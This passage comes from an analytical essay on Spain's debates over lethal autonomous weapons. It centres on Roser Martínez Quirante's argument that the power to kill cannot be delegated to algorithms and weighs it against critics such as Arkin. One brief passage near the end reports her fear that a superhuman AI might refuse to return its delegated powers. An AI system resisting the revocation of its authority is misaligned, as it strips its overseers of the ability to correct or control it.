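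Telos' *Hacia un marco ético para las guerras algorítmicas* (2025) places Spain with Austria, Mexico and Ireland among dozens of states demanding a preventive ban. Spain's wording in 2024 did not go that far, unless one assumes that its "prohibitions" would cover every weapon outside human control. A month before that article, 21 states put forward a draft resolution on the subject in the General Assembly. The United Nations' *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2025) lists Austria, Mexico and Ireland among them, but not Spain. States can add their names later, and the list doesn't show how Spain voted, but it doesn't support the idea that Spain was leading the call for a ban.

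The European Parliament had asked EU governments for more than this in 2018, two months before Martínez Quirante's speech in Geneva. Its *Résolution sur les systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2018) records that seven political groups from left to right put the resolution forward and that members adopted it by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. They wanted the EU to agree, before the CCW's November meeting, on a common position that would ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons. They also called for negotiations on "a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018).

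This is very close to what Martínez Quirante requested in her speech, and the large majority shows that the demand was not fringe in European politics. But the resolution did not bind governments, which control their own defence policy. Spain already agreed with the Parliament on opening negotiations but differed on whether they should aim for a ban.

### Military AI in Congress

In November 2021 the campaign's central demand appeared in a motion from an unlikely party, Vox, on the nationalist right. Vox tabled the motion, on military AI, in the Spanish parliament's joint national security committee. In the text, published by the Cortes Generales (2021), Vox argues that states should authorise lethal autonomous weapons only if a person can take back control at any moment, and that fully autonomous versions "must be prohibited". It also quotes a Spanish colonel, Ángel Gómez de Agreda, who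 wrote that attributing values to algorithms degrades human dignity by putting people on a level with machines. Martínez Quirante had also appealed to dignity in Geneva, but Vox could have drawn such ideas from other sources, and it cites the European Parliament's work on AI.

More than three years later, the defence committee of Congress debated a motion from the conservative People's Party to promote the "good use" of AI in defence. The members' concerns were far from the campaign's, as the transcript of 26 February 2025 shows (Congreso de los Diputados, 2025). Carlos Floriano, who presented the motion, called military AI a strategic necessity. He had asked an AI system whether Spain had a clear and ambitious strategy for military AI, and he read out its answer that the strategy was still maturing and needed more work. He thought this answer alone would justify supporting the motion.

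The Socialist speaker replied that the government already had a strategy, the one Spain had described to the UN, and that it covered the ethical conflicts AI might cause in defence. The speaker for Sumar, the left-wing party in the governing coalition, focused on whether Spain could still rely on the United States as an ally. Vox now wanted to ensure that rules from Brussels or international bodies did not limit Spain's freedom to develop military AI, which would make supporting a treaty awkward.

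None of them mentioned autonomous weapons, although several spoke of ethics, law or safety. Floriano rejected the amendments from Vox and the Socialists, and the committee passed the motion by 16 votes to 3, with 16 abstentions.

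## The argument put to Spanish and Catalan audiences, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, Martínez Quirante has asked Spanish and Catalan readers who may decide to kill on the state's behalf, a question nobody asked in that debate. As an administrative lawyer, she argues that this decision is a public power and that the authorities who hold it may not delegate it to a machine.

Martínez Quirante wrote some of the texts alone and others jointly. She is the sole author of the chapter on law in her 2018 book with Rodríguez Álvarez, which they later presented in Madrid. *El lado oscuro de la Inteligencia artificial* (2020), by Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez (credited as Rodríguez), condensed the argument for general readers. It appeared in IDEES, a journal that the Catalan government publishes through its Centre d'Estudis de Temes Contemporanis, though this did not amount to official support for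 the argument. There is also a Catalan version, *El costat fosc de la intel·ligència artificial*. *Tecnología y deshumanización*, by Rodríguez Álvarez and Martínez Quirante, discussed the same technology for the peace movement. It was published in the yearbook of CEIPAZ, one of the organisations behind the Madrid launch.

*La nueva huida del derecho administrativo a través de la Inteligencia Artificial*, which Martínez Quirante wrote alone, gives the fullest legal version of the argument and sets out why the state cannot delegate the power to kill. The chapter appeared in Mexico rather than Spain, after double-blind review, in *Digitalización de la guerra, lo humano, el arte y los espacios urbanos*, edited by González López, Hernández Mar and Rozga Luter (2021). Whole passages recur from one text to the next, so her argument changed less in these years than one might expect from the number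 of publications.

### A power the state cannot delegate

Administrative lawyers distinguish rule-bound decisions from discretionary ones. When the law fixes the fine for speeding, a camera and a computer can issue it. An official deciding whether to evacuate a street must weigh the circumstances and choose among several lawful answers. Martínez Quirante notes that authorities already automate rule-bound decisions. She objects to automating discretionary decisions that can have irreversible results, of which killing is the extreme case.

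Her title plays on the "flight from administrative law", a phrase Spanish lawyers use when public bodies act through private-law forms to escape its controls. She sees a new flight from human decision. In her view, a government that lets software choose whom to kill abandons powers it can neither renounce nor delegate. She cites the jurist Guaita, who wrote in 1960 that discretion was much wider in military administration than in civil administration. She argues that such wide powers need a strict hierarchy of people who answer for their use.

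A gun turret on a border shows what this means in practice. In their chapter *Ante el abismo del Armamento Autónomo*, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez mention an armed tower that the Turkish company ASELSAN built for the Syrian border. They also list South Korea's Super aEgis II, which can identify, track and destroy a distant target without an operator, although its maker said it would require a person to authorise live fire. Suppose a state sets up a turret like this on its own frontier:

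1. The constitution gives the state the monopoly on legitimate force, and parliament decides on war and peace.
2. The government and the high command decide to guard one stretch of border with the turret.
3. An officer turns this into an operation by fixing the sector, the hours and an instruction to fire on armed intruders who ignore a warning.
4. At three in the morning a man crosses the line with something long on his shoulder. He may be a soldier, a smuggler or a shepherd, and the possible responses are to warn him again, wait, send a patrol or fire.

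When a soldier has to authorise the shot, an unbroken chain of state authority connects parliament to a person who looks at this man and can refuse to fire. If the army removes that requirement, the software makes the choice in the fourth step. Martínez Quirante would call this a transfer of discretion, because the law allowed several responses and no official chose among them. She wants meaningful human control at every level of command, with communication in both directions, so a general's approval of the turret isn't enough.

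How serious she finds the problem depends on what is left for people to do. She describes four possible roles, following the American analyst Paul Scharre:

| What the person does | What the software does | Her examples |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies the target and authorises the attack | Detects and tracks | Mantis, an air-defence system |
| Sets the threats to attack, supervises, can cancel | Acts alone from detection to attack | Phalanx, which defends ships against missiles |
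| Switches the system on | Selects and attacks without further contact | Harpy, an Israeli drone; the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun |
| Watches | Creates and changes its own goals | None |

Her legal objection applies to Phalanx, Harpy and the SGR-A1 only if the software has a real choice between valid options. Shooting down a missile flying at a ship requires little judgment, so it is close to a rule-bound decision, but deciding whether to shoot a man on a border requires a great deal. She thinks weapons that set their own goals would threaten the survival of society as well as the law.

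### Whether the legal argument holds

Martínez Quirante makes two claims about delegation. In the 2018 book she cites article 9 of Spain's Law 40/2015, under which an authority can revoke a delegation at any time. A superior can also take back a single case (*avocación*), but an officer who learns about the man on the border only after the shot cannot do so. A turret that alerted the officer and waited a minute before firing might meet the requirement that delegation be revocable, but her stronger claim, that nobody may delegate the power to kill to an algorithm, would still rule it out.

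An army would probably reply that it has delegated nothing. It could argue that the turret holds no public office, so the officer who switched it on used his own discretion in advance, like an officer who lays a minefield. That comparison weakens the army's case somewhat, since most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. Article 9 governs delegation between public bodies, so Martínez Quirante can apply it to weapons only by analogy, and parliament could amend it.

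The stronger claim therefore needs a basis that parliament cannot easily change, and Martínez Quirante finds one in human dignity. Her main precedent is a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a 2005 law allowing the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court objected that the law treated the passengers as objects. This supports her view that saving more lives doesn't settle what a state may do. However, the order would have come from people, not software. The ruling protects the passengers from a kind of calculation whoever makes it, so it does not establish that a human decision would have respected them.

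The argument from delegation therefore depends partly on the argument from dignity that she made in Geneva, but it adds a reason that also applies in peacetime. International humanitarian law governs armed conflict, but police and border guards exercise public power every day. She is particularly worried that a state could send such weapons against an enemy it claims to have found among its own citizens.

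She also draws on the Spanish jurist Boix Palop to argue that if an algorithm fixes in advance how officials will act, it functions as a regulation and should meet the same standards: the authorities must publish it, it must not change by itself, and people must be able to challenge it in court. Targeting software that learns from new data would fail all three. The argument works well for software that awards grants or benefits, but less well for armies, which keep their rules of engagement secret even when soldiers apply them.

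### How much she would prohibit

In their 2018 book, the two authors go beyond a ban on using the weapons and want states to ban future weapons with general AI in advance, and even research that leads to them. In the introduction, they propose calling these future weapons "lethal independent weapons systems" because they think "autonomous" understates the danger.

In her own chapter, Martínez Quirante also calls for new criminal offences for people who create lethal weapons with "strong" AI for non-defensive purposes. She would treat research and development alone as evidence of a conspiracy. She writes that a democracy without such offences would be in flagrant breach of its own constitution. To support her argument, she cites the Nuremberg judgment, which held that men, not abstract entities, commit crimes, and American laws against conspiring to form monopolies.

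This seems much too broad. Research on recognising vehicles from the air helps rescue services as well as armies, and a researcher may not know who will use it. Her administrative proposals are more practical. She wants legal protection for employees who report dangerous projects. She also wants inspections modelled on the UN's nuclear inspections, with inspectors who can connect pieces of research that a company has split between laboratories.

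A few pages later she makes exceptions for autonomous weapons used in defence if the authorities can revoke the delegation, or if people keep meaningful control and the developers prove that their algorithms have "the basic characteristics of humanity". It is hard to see how any developer could prove this to her, since she says in the same chapter that machines will never feel emotions but only copy them.

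In one respect she asks for more than the coalition does. The 2021 paper criticises citizens' movements for seeking to ban the weapons only for military use, although Stop Killer Robots now includes policing and border control in its demands. She fears that Americans will claim a constitutional right to small armed drones for self-defence. She points out that an ordinary gun fires only if someone pulls the trigger, whereas such a drone could choose whom to shoot while its owner was elsewhere. She imagines 300 million of them replacing the country's 300 million guns. She offers that figure as a warning rather than a forecast, and notes that a federal judge ruled in 2018 that Massachusetts could ban assault rifles.

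### Can anyone program ethics?

In *Ante el abismo*, as in the earlier IDEES article, the two authors attack three "myths" about AI. The first is that a machine will behave ethically if programmers code it correctly. They argue that a machine can at most reproduce its programmers' ethics, and that programmers would have to choose between, for example, an ethics of duty and a utilitarian one. The code would then either make one group's idea of right and wrong permanent or change in a direction nobody could be sure of.

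The American roboticist Ronald Arkin gives the best-known reply, which Martínez Quirante quotes in her 2018 chapter. He argues that robots can be exposed to greater risks than soldiers, carry better sensors, and act without fear or anger. He thinks they might even distinguish lawful targets more reliably. For example, a soldier at a checkpoint may see a car approaching without slowing down. If he waits and it carries a bomb, he dies, so he may shoot a family whose brakes have failed. A robot can wait, because the army would lose only a machine. It only needs to hold its fire when the law requires it, which it can do without understanding the value of life.

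She concedes that these advantages are real and should not be dismissed, but replies that emotions also prevent killing. Soldiers in the trenches of the First World War arranged informal truces without orders, and people have refused to press a button that would have started an escalation. She is right that Arkin's list leaves out mercy. But fear and hatred have also led soldiers to massacre civilians, and she doesn't estimate which effect is larger. Her point is more convincing in the case of a government that wants to fire on its own people, because soldiers might refuse an order that a machine following its program would carry out.

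Her appeal to intuition is weaker. She quotes definitions of intuition as fast, unconscious judgement based on stored patterns of experience, a description that also fits a trained neural network fairly well. She also reports the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's warning that people should not always trust their intuitions. Her remaining claim is that machines do not feel, but a machine could obey the law without feeling anything.

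Martínez Quirante writes that states should ban autonomous weapons for ethical and legal reasons, even if the weapons gave better results. This is her main disagreement with Arkin. She would reject his robots even if they killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, and she would have to defend that choice to the families of civilians whom soldiers killed and the robots would have spared.

### Fairness and reliability

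Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez also dispute the belief that AI decides more fairly than people. They argue that it copies the prejudices of its makers, who are mostly white men. They cite a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Amazon's face-recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. They add that nobody can reconstruct how such a system reached a decision, so letting it operate freely is irresponsible.

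People are also biased and often can't explain their decisions. An engineer can run software on thousands of test cases, measure how often it misjudges each group and correct it, which nobody can do with a soldier. So the software's bias alone is not evidence that people decide more fairly. But the tests must resemble the place where the army will use the weapon, and an enemy will try to make that place look different. Error rates also depend on the technology of the time, so results from 2018 are weak evidence about software in 2026.

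Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez accept that AI may be more reliable than people in very specific tasks, but never in general. In the IDEES article, they support this with figures from British police, whose face-recognition system was right only 5% of the time when it identified people at a carnival as criminals. They call this an average error of 95%, which is misleading. Suppose the cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted, and the system flags all ten but also 190 others by mistake. Only 5% of its 200 alerts are correct, but it has wrongly flagged fewer than one in 500 innocent people.

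The example still supports their argument. If a weapon searched a city of 100,000 people for ten fighters with the same accuracy, 95% of the people it attacked would be civilians. A low error rate can therefore be disastrous where lawful targets are rare, however the software works.

Their evidence from actual warfare is poor. In the introduction to the 2018 book, they blame a Saudi drone, which they call "a true LAWS", for the August 2018 strike in Yemen that killed dozens of children on a bus. They describe the drone's range, altitude and bombs, but give no evidence that software chose the bus. In *Ante el abismo*, they write that all the systems in a census of 256 autonomous weapons have, or can have, human control at some point, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about the Saudi drone.

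They also warn of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's judgement because they expect it to be better than their own. The Patriot crews in Iraq seem to have made that mistake. The warning creates a difficulty for the campaign because, if operators usually approve the computer's recommendations, human control has to give them enough time and independent information to disagree, and armies buy these systems partly to save time.

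### The intelligence explosion

In the same chapter the authors call AI a mere simulation of intelligence. They dismiss an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next, as an interesting theoretical exercise that does not fit "our material reality".

AI progress has made that judgement out of date. AI companies now use their own models to write code and to help with research on the next ones, which is how such a process would begin. This is not yet an explosion, and the gains may level off, but the idea is no longer science fiction, whether one calls the result intelligence or a simulation.

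The dismissal also fits badly with the 2018 book, in which Martínez Quirante feared that an AI superior to humans might refuse to give back its delegated powers. That fear seems less speculative now than it did then. If an AI did refuse, nobody could enforce the legal right to revoke the delegation.

Her central claim does not depend on any of this, because a machine that outperformed every general would still hold no public office, and nobody would have given it authority over life and death. But better machines make the claim harder to uphold, since a state that insists on human decisions may lose to one that does not.

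### The 2026 interview

In June 2026 Martínez Quirante spoke at a security and defence seminar that the Association of European Journalists held in Toledo. Requena interviewed her there for the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE (*Roser Martínez*, 2026). The headline quotes her as saying that data is "the new oil of war". She and Rodríguez Álvarez had already compared data with oil in IDEES, but their main concern there was privacy.

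In *Os dados são o novo petróleo da guerra, dos drones, dos algoritmos* (2026), the Portuguese broadcaster RTP reported Martínez Quirante's concern that lethal autonomous weapons will eventually make decisions independently of humans. Asked how far the technological revolution in defence would go, she said she saw no limits, because development would be continuous. She called for regulation, saying that governments, armed forces, police and operators could act freely only where rules defined the limits of their actions.

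She also called technology a good thing and said that Spanish development was at the forefront, naming the large defence company Indra and the engineering firm GTD. Her tone was very different from that of the 2018 book, in which she wanted researchers prosecuted and criticised secret dealings between universities, arms companies and the state.

Martínez Quirante's position may not have changed. A ban is one kind of rule, so she could ask for regulation without giving up the ban, and she had already accepted defensive systems under conditions in 2018. Her remark that development has no limits is compatible with a ban if she meant what engineers will be able to do rather than what states should permit. Her emphasis on rules was also close to what ICRAC was asking for by then. She could admire a company's engineering and still want to forbid it to build a particular weapon, and a few friendly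 words about two companies are too little to show that she had changed her mind about research.
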